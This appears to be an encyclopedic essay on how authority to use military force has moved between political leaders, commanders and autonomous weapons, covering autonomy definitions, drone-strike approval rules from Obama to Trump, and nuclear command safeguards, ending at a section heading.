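# Centralised military command and machine authority over the use of force

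## Who may order an attack, and what a machine can be allowed to decide

Armed forces spread the authority to use force across ranks. A head of government decides to go to war, a general decides what a campaign should achieve, and a captain or gun crew decides to fire at a particular target. Technology has changed who makes that last decision. The telegraph, radio and satellite video let presidents and distant headquarters make decisions that officers near the fighting had once made, which seems to move authority up the hierarchy. Since about 1980, armed forces have also fielded weapons that select and attack a target with no further human order, which seems to give authority to a machine at the bottom.

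### Command, control and delegation

The chain of command is the line of officers and officials through which orders pass down and responsibility passes up. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on artificial intelligence in national security, describes it as a "properly designated succession of individuals". Under that wording, a machine may carry messages between people in the chain or act on an order from one of them, but it cannot be part of the chain.

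"Command" and "control" usually appear together but are different kinds of work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates them by timing. Command sets the intent and starting conditions of an operation, and control adjusts those conditions as events unfold. Australian doctrine, discussed in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), further divides command by separating a commander's responsibility, authority and accountability from the work of making decisions and leading. An officer can therefore delegate some decisions to another person or a machine and still answer for the result. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, goes further in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New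 American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argues that people can never transfer responsibility for the use of force to a machine, whatever tasks they give it.

Under centralised command, senior commanders or political leaders keep decisions that people nearer the fighting could take. Under mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, superiors state the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates choose how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues describe most real arrangements as hybrids of the two.

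Superiors who delegate can still limit what their subordinates do through rules of engagement, which are standing orders that specify when, where and against whom force may be used. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-01 Counterair Operations* says that even restrictive rules do not amount to centralised command. It gives the example of Operation Southern Watch, the patrols over southern Iraq between the two Gulf wars, in which pilots faced many restrictions on attacking Iraqi air defences but superiors interfered very little in how they flew each mission. The doctrine also says that rules can become so tight that crews stop acting and wait for approval, which in effect centralises command.

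Engagement authority is the recognised power to order an attack on a particular target. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, the commander responsible for air defence across a region may pass this authority down to a ground radar and control centre. Where crews have trouble telling friend from foe, that centre may be the lowest tactical level to hold it.

Air-defence commanders also set a weapons control status, which fixes in advance how readily units may fire. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* lists three NATO settings. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only when it is under attack or has a formal order. Under "weapons tight", it fires only at targets confirmed as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. By choosing a setting, the commander decides part of every later engagement before any aircraft appears, and the crew then judges whether a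 particular aircraft meets the condition. Machine authority, meaning permission for a machine to decide on an attack without a further human order, goes further by leaving that judgement to software.

### Three decisions and the machine's share of them

Arguments about who "decides" on an attack tend to conflate three decisions. The first is what the objective is, such as stopping missile fire on a port. The second is which targets, meaning particular objects or people, to attack for the sake of that objective. The third is whether to fire at one of those targets at a given moment, which requires judging that nothing has changed to forbid it. "A human made the decision" can be true of the objective and false of the other two. A machine "decides" when its software's output starts the attack without a further order from a person.

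The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main US policy on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...", where "engage" means attack. No definition is universally accepted, according to Hepworth and colleagues, but writers cite this one most often. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. A semi-autonomous weapon should attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, even if it steers itself to them. Work explains in the CNAS paper that a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, but activates an autonomous weapon before the target is chosen.

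Much then depends on how narrowly the person has to choose the target. Under the Department of Defense directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not. An order to "attack any tank of this type" therefore leaves the selection to the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a less clear case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that may not have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say that the officer who approved the attack selected them.

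Engineering alone does not determine whether a weapon is called autonomous either. The US company Anduril says its Altius drone can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous only when its users choose to let it act alone. That definition fits machine authority well, since authority is a matter of permission. It fits the directive less well, because the directive's approval rules for autonomous weapons also cover weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

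Three phrases describe where the person stands:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack.
- With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop attacks that the machine starts. This is a form of command by negation, an older military arrangement in which a subordinate acts as planned unless a superior forbids it.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises once the weapon is active. The US Navy fielded such a weapon in the early 1980s, a Tomahawk missile that flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area that the ship could have reached at full speed. The navy never used it in combat.

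Keeping a person in the loop at every step can require more people than any force has. In the CNAS paper, Work gives the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each finds a vehicle within seconds. Approving each munition's target individually would take 40 operators for one bomb. US policy treats the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person has already selected the group of vehicles.

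A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans but leaves the formal decision with a person. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched one called Agent Network, whose AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The term "decision support" can understate the machine's role. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses which sources to search has already acquired some decision rights, because it determines what information the commander has to reason with, and that this can happen without anyone in the organisation intending it. They infer this from how such systems work and have not measured it in a headquarters. If they are right, the effect will be strongest where people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

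### A launcher on a truck

Suppose that on Monday a theatre commander, the officer in charge of operations across a whole region, orders forces to stop enemy missile attacks on a port. At 10:00 on Tuesday, a sensor detects a truck with a long covered load pulling off a road. The truck may be a missile launcher or may be carrying drilling pipe. If it is a launcher, its crew can set up, fire and leave by 10:15. The times are invented, but this is a standard problem for U.S. Air Force planners, who treat mobile missiles as time-sensitive targets and may keep armed aircraft circling in wait for them.

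The force could deal with the truck in four ways. Two of them use an autonomous weapon, which an officer launched at 09:00 to search a marked area for anything that matches a stored library of launcher signatures.

| Arrangement | Who set the objective | Who chose the truck as a target | Who decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval from a distant headquarters | Theatre commander, Monday | Senior officer at headquarters, 10:13 | The same officer, 10:13; an aircrew carries out the order |
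| On-scene officer's judgement | Theatre commander, Monday | Officer on the scene, 10:04 | The same officer, 10:04 |
| Supervised autonomous weapon | Theatre commander, Monday | The weapon, 10:02 | The weapon, 10:02, unless an operator stops it before impact at 10:03 |
| Unsupervised autonomous weapon | Theatre commander, Monday | The weapon, 10:02 | The weapon, 10:02; the last human decision came at 09:00 |

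The same person sets the objective in every case. Headquarters and the officer on the scene each choose the truck and order the attack at the same time, but the two decisions can be separated. Headquarters could approve the truck as a target and leave it to the aircrew to hold fire if a bus pulls up beside it. With the autonomous weapons, the human decision comes an hour before the truck appears. The officer who launches the weapon chooses a class of object, an area and a duration, which under the US directive is not the same as choosing this truck.

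Supervision gives an operator a short time to stop an attack. How useful this is depends on what the operator can see and how many other weapons they are watching. Supervision also requires a communications link. If jamming cuts it, the weapon either breaks off or attacks without supervision, depending on how its designers and users set it up beforehand.

The United States built something close to the unsupervised version, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, in response to the 1991 Gulf War, in which missile crews fired and then drove off to hide. As Work describes it in the CNAS paper, the system could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but Defense Department leaders never fielded it because the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the area and length of the search. A data link to an operator could have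 eased that concern, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

People also misidentify targets. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those mistakes. Work takes this as a reason to expect fewer errors from better recognition software. It is a fair reason to look for a reduction, but the figure measures human error and doesn't show how often software would make mistakes doing the same job.

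### The time budget

What rules out headquarters in the truck example is the clock. The time budget is the time between detecting a target or threat and the last moment at which action is useful; for the truck it is 15 minutes from the first sensor contact. An attack that needs approval from above can succeed only if

**detection + transmission upward + decision + transmission downward + weapon flight < time available**

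and only if the link works in both directions. Detection here means the time needed to turn a first contact into a recognisable target. Say that takes two minutes, each transmission takes one, headquarters deliberates for ten, and the weapon flies for six. The total is 20 minutes, and the weapon lands on an empty verge five minutes after the truck has gone. The officer on the scene transmits nothing and decides in two minutes, so the sum is 2 + 2 + 6 = 10. An autonomous weapon already overhead needs about three.

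Headquarters can still act in time. If its staff could decide in four minutes, the total would fall to 14 minutes and the strike would arrive with a minute to spare. Delay hardly matters when the target is a bridge or a bunker, which will still be there tomorrow. But if the link fails, deciding faster will not help.

Better communications shorten the two transmission terms, but in Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002 they often did not shorten the total. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth, in a passage that the U.S. Air Force reprints in its doctrine, found that technology had in some cases shortened the sensor-to-weapon link from hours to minutes. But the same connections let senior leaders and their staffs join in, which overloaded the approval process. The sequence from detection to attack grew longer, and some moving targets got away.

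Approval capacity is the number of proposed attacks that the available people can review properly in a given time. Four officers who each need ten minutes per proposal can review 24 an hour. If sensors and software produce 40 proposals in an hour, 16 are still waiting at the end of it, and the wait counts as decision time. The headquarters can add reviewers, let some targets go, spend less time on each proposal, or let other people or a machine decide.

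### Two claims

Whether centralised command and machine authority really conflict depends on two claims. The first is that decisions on the use of force tend to move up the chain of command, because communications let leaders intervene and the fear of escalation makes them want to. Lambeth's account of the Afghan campaign supports this claim, saying that senior leaders often stepped in "simply because they could". Hepworth and colleagues instead see a shift back towards decentralised command, as digital systems produce more information than a few people at the top can handle.

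The second claim is that moving these decisions up the chain of command conflicts with giving them to machines. The truck example supports this, since a weapon that attacks on its own at 10:02 gives a superior no chance to look at the truck and refuse. But the example does not specify the rank of the person who set the weapon's limits at 09:00. That person could have been a lieutenant, or a president who trusted the machine to keep to those limits more closely than a lieutenant would.

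## How communications and politics drew decisions upward, from the 1850s to the drone era

Generals kept tactical decisions in their own hands long before the telegraph. The Strategy Bridge's *The Failed Thermostat* (2018) compares Frederick the Great, king of Prussia from 1740 to 1786, with Napoleon. Frederick centralised both the planning and the execution of his battles. Napoleon at his peak planned centrally but relied on subordinates to act on their own, sometimes in ways he had not foreseen. Both men had to be near a battle to control it, so the claim that command has become more centralised is mostly about how far from the battle a commander can be and still control it.

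Communications let distant leaders intervene, but their reasons for doing so are political, including fear of a wider war, blame for civilian deaths and distrust of the officer on the spot. Communications have improved almost continuously since the 1850s, while these political concerns have come and gone. The degree of control from above has followed the concerns more closely than the technology.

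### The telegraph and the Prussian answer

In April 1855 a cable under the Black Sea linked the British and French armies in the Crimea to their capitals. Singer (2009) writes in *Tactical Generals*, an essay on how communications have changed command, that generals in England were soon sending daily plans to the front. A commander could still ignore instructions sent by cable. Aimable Pélissier, who led the French army in the Crimea, pressed on with the siege of Sevastopol while Napoleon III urged a different campaign on him from Paris.

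Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff for three decades from 1857, used the telegraph to move armies but did not try to fight battles with it. In June 1866 he stayed in Berlin for the first two weeks of the war against Austria and directed three armies towards Bohemia by rail and telegraph. The armies started on a front several hundred kilometres wide. Reports were already old when they reached him, and the situation changed again before his answers arrived, so detailed orders would often have been out of date.

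Moltke therefore sent directives, which gave an army commander the purpose of the operation and what headquarters knew about the enemy and the neighbouring armies, and left the method to him. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, credit Moltke with a central part in developing what German officers came to call *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". It was as much a response to the limits of the telegraph as a theory of leadership, and modern mission command descends from it.

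This freedom carried risks. At the start of the war with France in 1870, General Karl von Steinmetz attacked on his own initiative, against Moltke's plans, and his troops suffered heavy losses. Higher headquarters also still interfered, and Prussian generals complained about its constant telegrams, according to Defense One's *The Army Wants to Let Troops off the ‘Digital Leash’*. The article claims that every improvement in information technology has led to more centralised and direct control.

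The German army's use of radio is hard to reconcile with that rule. Between the world wars, German officers adopted radio quickly and used it to pass orders, share information and coordinate tanks, infantry and artillery. In the same years, Simonetti and Tripodi recount, German doctrine pushed decisions down to junior leaders and expected them to use their own judgement. During the war, Singer writes, Adolf Hitler began sending highly detailed orders to individual units on the Eastern Front, bypassing the army's command staff. Radio made this possible, but the army had had radios for years without commanding in that way, and the difference was that Hitler had lost trust in his generals.

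### Fear of a wider war: Cuba and Vietnam

Nuclear weapons gave elected leaders their own strong reason to draw decisions upward. *Book Review Roundtable*, by Dempsey, Cohen and colleagues, discusses *Command*, a history of the politics of military operations since the Second World War by the British strategist Lawrence Freedman. Freedman argues that commanders have had a greater need for control since it became possible for a local war to set off a third world war. An early warning came in Korea in 1950 when, in Cohen's summary, General Douglas MacArthur disobeyed orders and advanced to the Yalu River on the Chinese border, which brought China into the war and led to his dismissal.

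President John F. Kennedy kept much tighter control in October 1962, when he ordered a naval quarantine of Cuba to stop Soviet missiles from reaching the island. He and a small group of advisers in Washington decided which ships the navy would stop. They let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, pass on 25 October. The next day, sailors boarded their first ship, the *Marucla*. It was a freighter on a Soviet charter but registered in Lebanon, so boarding it gave Moscow less cause for offence. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, went to the navy's command centre in the Pentagon and questioned Admiral George Anderson about how his ships would make the first interception. Accounts of their exact words differ, but the two men argued over whether this was the secretary's business.

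During the Cuban missile crisis, the usual case for trusting the officer on the scene was weak, because a captain following ordinary blockade procedure might have disabled a Soviet ship and started a nuclear war. The captain would have known more than Kennedy about the ship ahead, but less about what Kennedy was trying to signal to Moscow. Leaders still did not control everything that mattered. On 27 October 1962 a US reconnaissance aircraft strayed over Soviet territory, and Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another over the island without permission from Moscow.

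From 1965 to 1968, President Lyndon Johnson closely controlled the bombing of North Vietnam. He and a few advisers selected targets, often over lunch on Tuesdays, and put areas around Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border off limits. They feared that China or the Soviet Union would enter the war, as China had in Korea. Michael Wynne, a former secretary of the Air Force whom Singer quotes, warned that with modern video a similar president could follow the war "all the way down into the foxhole."

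Johnson left most bombing inside South Vietnam to his commanders there, unlike the bombing of the North, even though the same communications reached Saigon and the bombing was very heavy. Bombing the South was unlikely to bring China into the war. This is the closest case here to a controlled comparison of communications and politics as causes, because the president, the air forces and the equipment were the same but the fear of escalation differed.

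Memories of an earlier war can also lead politicians to leave more decisions to commanders. According to Dempsey, George W. Bush concluded from Vietnam that a president should not appear to meddle in military affairs, and as a result the armed forces in Afghanistan were largely free from political scrutiny. Dempsey considers this a failure because commanders could pursue a plan that needed a generation of commitment while four presidents in a row had doubts about staying.

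### The *Mayaguez* and the price of certainty

In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American cargo ship, the *Mayaguez*. According to Singer, the commander on the scene during the rescue attempt received so much advice and so many orders from Washington that he eventually "just turned the radios off." Critics of centralised command often cite the story.

Another decision in the episode supports central control. US aircraft were attacking boats to stop the Cambodians from moving the crew to the mainland when a pilot reported that one fishing boat might have Westerners on board. The question went up to the White House, where President Gerald Ford and his advisers chose not to sink the boat. The crew of the *Mayaguez* was on it. The pilot had noticed the crucial detail and sensibly asked for a decision, and the link to Washington gave the people who most wanted the crew alive time to rule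 out sinking the boat.

Ten years later the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld published *Command in War*, still the best-known argument against expecting technology to settle such questions. His cases run from antiquity through Napoleon and Moltke to the Americans in Vietnam. In its synopsis, the bookseller Powell's describes the constant theme as an "endless search for certainty" about the enemy and one's own forces. The telegraph, the radio and the helicopter each created new possibilities and limitations for commanders.

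Van Creveld argues, roughly, that an organisation that lacks the information it needs for a task can respond in two ways. It can increase its capacity to gather and process information, with more sensors, more reports and a larger central staff. Or it can rearrange the task so that each part needs less information from the others, for example by giving a subordinate a self-contained mission and the forces to carry it out. In his account, armies with new equipment tend to choose the first. But every report takes time to write, send, read and compare with others while the enemy keeps moving, so headquarters can end up with a fuller picture of a situation that has passed.

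In his account of Vietnam, a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, with the brigade commander in another helicopter above that and the division commander higher still. They could all see the ground and speak to him, but they could not see the enemy under the trees much better than he could, and he had to answer their questions while fighting.

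The argument is that more information can be useful, but gathering it causes delay and leaves some kinds of uncertainty unresolved. A second drone pass over the truck with the covered load might settle whether it is a launcher. But the pass might take five of the 15 minutes available, and headquarters would still not know whether the crew plans to fire.

### Networks, and the air war over Kosovo

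In the late 1990s, American officers and theorists promoted network-centric warfare, the idea that armed forces fight better when a shared network connects all their sensors, commanders and weapons. Many supporters expected it to decentralise command, because a junior officer who could see the whole battlefield would need fewer instructions. Singer reported in 2009 that command had so far become more centralised, because the network gave senior officers the same view and they used it.

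Simonetti and Tripodi explain why this might happen. A commander who must rely on occasional reports behaves like a coach, who prepares a team and then lets it play. If the commander can see every unit on a screen and speak to each one, he or she is tempted to move them like chess pieces. Leaders in the capital who can contact a squad directly can also bypass the operational level of command, the headquarters that turn national aims into campaigns. The argument is about what the systems allow, and Simonetti and Tripodi do not count how often senior officers actually intervened.

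NATO's 78-day bombing of Serbia in 1999, which aimed to stop Serbian attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, shows that decisions also moved upward for political reasons other than fear of the enemy. The alliance had 19 members, and leaders in Washington, London and Paris reviewed sensitive targets before aircraft could attack them. According to an account on the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, planners thought NATO's most vulnerable point was its own cohesion, so they avoided, or weighed with great care, any target whose destruction might lose them allied support. The account describes the campaign as less efficient than the 1991 Gulf War, and some of that inefficiency as unavoidable. An air commander with a free hand might have won faster, but might also have lost a member government's support.

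Layers of approval did not stop US bombers from mistakenly striking the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war. The strike killed three people. Intelligence officers had wrongly identified the site as a Serbian arms agency, and reviewers at several levels missed the error because their databases also had the embassy in the wrong place. Another level of approval helps only if the reviewer knows something the people below don't, or checks something they haven't.

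### Generals at the video screen

Unlike the telegraph and radio, live video from drones let distant leaders see the target. Singer's best-known example is a four-star general who proudly told him about spending two hours watching footage from a Predator drone. The general saw two insurgent leaders enter a compound and armed men come and go. He decided that the compound was a legitimate target, ordered the strike, and chose the size of the bomb.

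The general had reasons to choose the bomb himself, since he would have to answer for any civilian deaths and knew best what he wanted from the operation. His two hours may well have produced a sounder decision than a hurried captain would have made. Singer objects that the general spent them on a choice a captain could have made, while putting aside questions of strategy that no captain could take over. Singer calls such officers "tactical generals", the reverse of the "strategic corporal", US Marine general Charles Krulak's phrase for the junior soldier whose actions can affect a whole war.

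Officers told Singer many such stories. During one battle in Iraq, four generals told a battalion commander where to put his units. A brigadier general watching a Predator feed in Baghdad radioed a special forces captain, four levels below him, to tell him where to position individual soldiers. A Marine officer in Afghanistan seized a town 50 miles away after one senior commander ordered him to take it, another ordered him to take only the road outside it, and a third ordered him to stay within five miles of his base.

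Live video and digital maps can also mislead commanders who are not there. During Operation Anaconda, a battle in eastern Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. In the invasion of Iraq a year later, General Tommy Franks saw US units alone on a digital map and concluded they were idle. They were in one of the hardest fights of the campaign, against irregular groups too small to have their own symbols.

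Almost all of this comes from interviews, many of them anonymous, and from books about particular battles. Officers remember the general who interrupted them better than the many who left them alone, so their stories can't be used to judge how common the practice was. But they establish that it happened at several levels, in two wars and in different services. In one account of the resulting delays, an Air Force officer had information that he believed could have saved lives, and it "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours."

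### Who approves a strike outside a war zone

The best-documented case of authority moving up and down the chain of command is found in US rules for killing or capturing suspected terrorists in places such as Yemen and Somalia, outside what the government calls areas of active hostilities. Four sets of decisions by three presidents changed who had to approve these operations.

A leaked Pentagon study describes how strikes were approved in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, under President Barack Obama. According to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, a proposal to attack someone needed the agreement of seven decision-makers, including the president. According to The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, his approval gave special operations forces 60 days to attack the person. The strike then needed the consent of the regional military command, the US ambassador and the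 CIA station chief, and the host government was also supposed to agree. A slide from the study, which reads "One Disagrees = STOP", shows that a single objection was enough to halt the process.

Obama's written rules followed in May 2013. Under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), the president approved the operational plan, which set out the aims, duration and conditions for strikes. The head of the agency carrying out the attack, such as the secretary of defense, could then approve a named person as a target if the other cabinet-level officials agreed unanimously and the president had been told. The president decided when the officials disagreed or when the target was a "U.S. person", a category that includes American citizens. An agency also needed his approval to depart from the plan to catch a fleeting target.

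| Rules | The president's part | Who could approve a named target |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Approved each operational plan and settled disagreements | Agency head, if cabinet-level officials agreed and the president knew |
| Trump, 2017 | Approved action against new groups and in some other cases | The level that each approved proposal specified |
| Biden, 2022 | Approved each country plan | The president |
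| Trump, 2025 | Restored the 2017 rules | As in 2017 |

The stated aim of Donald Trump's rules, the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), was to empower the heads of agencies. An agency could propose a "persistent campaign" or a strike on one target, and had to state in each proposal the level to which it would delegate approval. Joe Biden reversed this in 2022 when he approved the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, under which agencies submitted names for the president's own decision. An approval normally lasted until the next annual review.

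These changes mostly concern the choice of target. Each set of rules kept central control over who could be killed but delegated the decision of when to fire. Even in Biden's system, the president put a person on a list and somebody lower down decided when to fire. Obama's 2013 process gave the White House much control, but the military or the CIA still commanded the operation, as The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) points out.

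Commanders could also bypass the White House by describing a strike as defensive. The Obama and Biden rules did not cover the defence of US forces or their partners, and a regional command could usually approve such strikes on its own. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* reports that the Pentagon under Obama interpreted defence broadly in Somalia. A former official described the practice as "close air support without authorization." It also widened the war, because after repeated defensive strikes on ordinary fighters of the Islamist group al-Shabaab, the administration decided that its legal authority covered the whole group.

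Trump cancelled Biden's rules on 30 January 2025 and restored his earlier ones, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The next month Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed a directive giving commanders in Africa more freedom to choose targets. An official told Air Force Times, in *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), that the change was partly a response to White House involvement, which had slowed attacks on time-sensitive targets and which military leaders thought excessive.

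Authority also moved down elsewhere. In December 2025 the Pentagon replaced about ten older memoranda on drones over its bases in the United States with one that leaves the defence of that airspace to base commanders' discretion, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. Yet a president can hand routine strikes to commanders and still keep those with the largest political consequences. In the same year, by the White House's account, Trump himself directed the strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen and on three Iranian nuclear sites, and ordered attacks on boats that his administration linked to drug trafficking. It is unclear from that account whether he chose individual boats.

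### What approval from above did to speed and to civilian deaths

In the leaked Pentagon study, the average proposal took 79 days to win approval, according to the legal website Lawfare. Without the slowest case, the average was 58 days, and the fastest took 27. Officials rejected four of the 24 proposals. Analysts had studied the people in question for an average of six years, so a two-month review added little to the total time. The same procedure would in effect rule out action against a target that appears without warning and leaves within the hour.

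The main study of civilian deaths is *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), which looks at US drone strikes in Pakistan. It tests the effect of Obama's requirement of "near certainty" that a strike would kill no civilians, which replaced the earlier standard of "reasonable certainty". The researchers concluded from interviews with officials that the requirement took effect around July 2011, two years before Obama announced it. They then fitted one trend to civilian deaths in the months before that date and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the two trends at that date.

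The gap was about 12 deaths a month. In the raw data, the monthly average fell from 11.9 civilian deaths to 1.7. Less frequent strikes explain only part of the fall. By the study's counts, 263 strikes before July 2011 killed 607 civilians, or 2.3 per strike, and 167 strikes afterwards killed 90, or about 0.5 per strike. In Modern War Institute's *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes*, the same researchers argue that the stricter standard did not expose the United States to attacks from Pakistan, though a few years without a rare event is weak evidence.

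The estimate is less certain than the raw fall. By the study's most cautious calculation, a gap of that size would appear by chance about 7 times in 100 if the new standard had made no difference. When Raman and colleagues compared four years on either side of the date instead of 22 months, the gap shrank to 8.5 deaths and the probability rose to 14 in 100. They had also confirmed the date by searching the same casualty data for a break, which makes a gap at that date easier to find.

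The study also does not isolate the effect of the level of approval, because a stricter standard, closer legal review and more careful damage estimates arrived together with more senior attention. Other figures suggest that the formal chain of approval was not decisive. The Council on Foreign Relations found that the 2013 rules did not apply to Pakistan, yet it counted only one civilian death in 44 strikes there after Obama issued them. It counted 25 civilian deaths in the other 52 strikes in its count. Different targets and terrain could account for much of that difference, and reports from remote areas are unreliable. CNA (2014), a US research organisation, judged that operations in Pakistan and Yemen were not fully meeting the 2013 rules' two aims of success against the target and fewer civilian casualties.

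A better test would compare Obama's rules with Trump's, since both required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt but placed approval at different levels. Even that would be hard to interpret, because US drone strikes increased before Trump had issued any new rules. They rose from one every 5.4 days under Obama to about one a day in the first three months of 2017, according to the Stimson Center's *New US Drone Policy* (2017). A senior defence official who spoke to CBS News in 2025 expected looser approval to weaken terrorist groups faster but also to raise the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths. Both expectations are reasonable, but nobody has yet measured the size of either effect separately from the other changes.

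### Why the trend is weaker than it looks

Official doctrine, by contrast, has favoured decentralisation for decades. The US Army's 1962 operations manual called for it, along with "a high degree of individual initiative", according to a post on the military forum RallyPoint (2016). The army adopted the term "mission command" in 2003, and US joint doctrine still prescribes mission-type orders. This is weaker evidence against centralisation than it seems. An army may keep repeating an instruction because its officers do not follow it, and commanders in Vietnam still stacked up in helicopters above the fighting despite the 1962 manual.

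In 2017 General Mark Milley, then the army's chief of staff, criticised army leaders for using information technology to micromanage troops. He expected enemies to cut communication links with jammers, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons, and wanted leaders to accept some failure while subordinates learned to act alone. Defense One doubted that leaders would find this easy. Databases now expose small failures that once went unnoticed, and subordinates who can ask for guidance at any hour tend to do so, which sends some decisions up the chain of command.

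Singer's sources worried about how this would affect the next generation of officers. A former Predator squadron commander described a lieutenant who learns that the people watching the screens know better, and who later becomes a general without ever making such decisions. If that happens, superiors will have a reason to centralise further, because they would be right to distrust officers with so little practice.

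In Cohen's reading of Freedman's history, central control seems to have risen and fallen more than it has steadily increased, and that pattern fits these cases better than Defense One's rule does. Leaders in a capital can now see and direct far more of a distant operation than they could in 1850, 1950 or even 1990. But they have used that power most in small operations that carried large political risks, and much less where they felt safe or had too much else to watch.

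Conditions after 2001 also favoured central control. As Cohen points out, special forces carry out only so many raids in a night, so senior leaders had time to follow them. Waiting did little harm when commanders believed that careless force would create more insurgents. In the terms used earlier, approval capacity was ample and the time budget was long. A war between large armies would remove both advantages, and a headquarters that transmitted constantly would be easier for the enemy to find. In such a war between nuclear powers, leaders would have the least time to approve each dangerous attack themselves, even though their motive to do so would be strongest.

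## Nuclear weapons: central control, advance delegation and automatic retaliation, from the 1950s

Political leaders have kept the decision to use nuclear weapons to themselves more firmly than any other military decision. In the United States, only the president can order their use, and no other official has a formal veto. Under attack, the president may have very little time to decide. A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. Satellites need a minute or so to detect the launch. Officers then need several minutes to check the warning and reach the president, and missile crews need a few more to receive an order and fire. By common estimates, this leaves the president around ten minutes to decide if the missile comes from a Russian silo, and perhaps none if it comes from a submarine near the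 coast.

A president could wait, because submarines at sea would survive the attack. But the attack might kill the president or cut the links to the submarines, and then nobody with the authority to order retaliation could reach the crews able to carry it out.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons should always fire on a valid order and never without one. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet.

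In an example with invented numbers, a missile crew receives orders over a radio channel that has a 10% chance of failing during an attack and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of delivering a false order that looks genuine. Engineers can add a second, identical channel, but they must then decide whether the crew should obey an order that arrives on either channel or require it to arrive on both.

| Rule for the crew | Chance that a valid order fails | Chance each year of obeying a false order |
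|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Obey either of two channels | 1% | About 2 in 10,000 |
| Obey only if both agree | 19% | 1 in 100 million |

The last figure is correct only if the channels fail independently. If both run through the same computer, one fault can corrupt both, and the risk is far higher than the multiplication gives.

Leaders have good reason to prioritise preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons in peacetime ("never"), but in a crisis they come under pressure to make sure the weapons can be used when ordered ("always"), by putting forces on alert and giving commanders more freedom. Officers are also most likely to believe a false report during a crisis.

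### Coded locks

In late 1960, members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, in some cases with little more than a lone American sentry to stop an allied pilot from taking off with one. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for US nuclear weapons in Europe.

A lock of this kind physically prevents a crew from firing without permission, rather than only forbidding it. It interrupts the electrical path that arms the warhead until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. Designers buried the lock deep inside the weapon so that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to get around it.

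Some of the armed forces disliked the idea because the code still has to reach the weapon. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, kept the launch code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Until the 1990s, the US Navy's missile submarines had no lock that needed a code from outside, because a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio. The officers on board, acting together, could have fired the missiles without one.

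British submarines have operated without such locks. Each new prime minister instead writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, who opens it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the British government. The contents are secret, but the prime minister may order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the commander.

Locks on nuclear weapons protect against theft and against a crew acting alone, but not against a president who gives a valid order because of a false warning.

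### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

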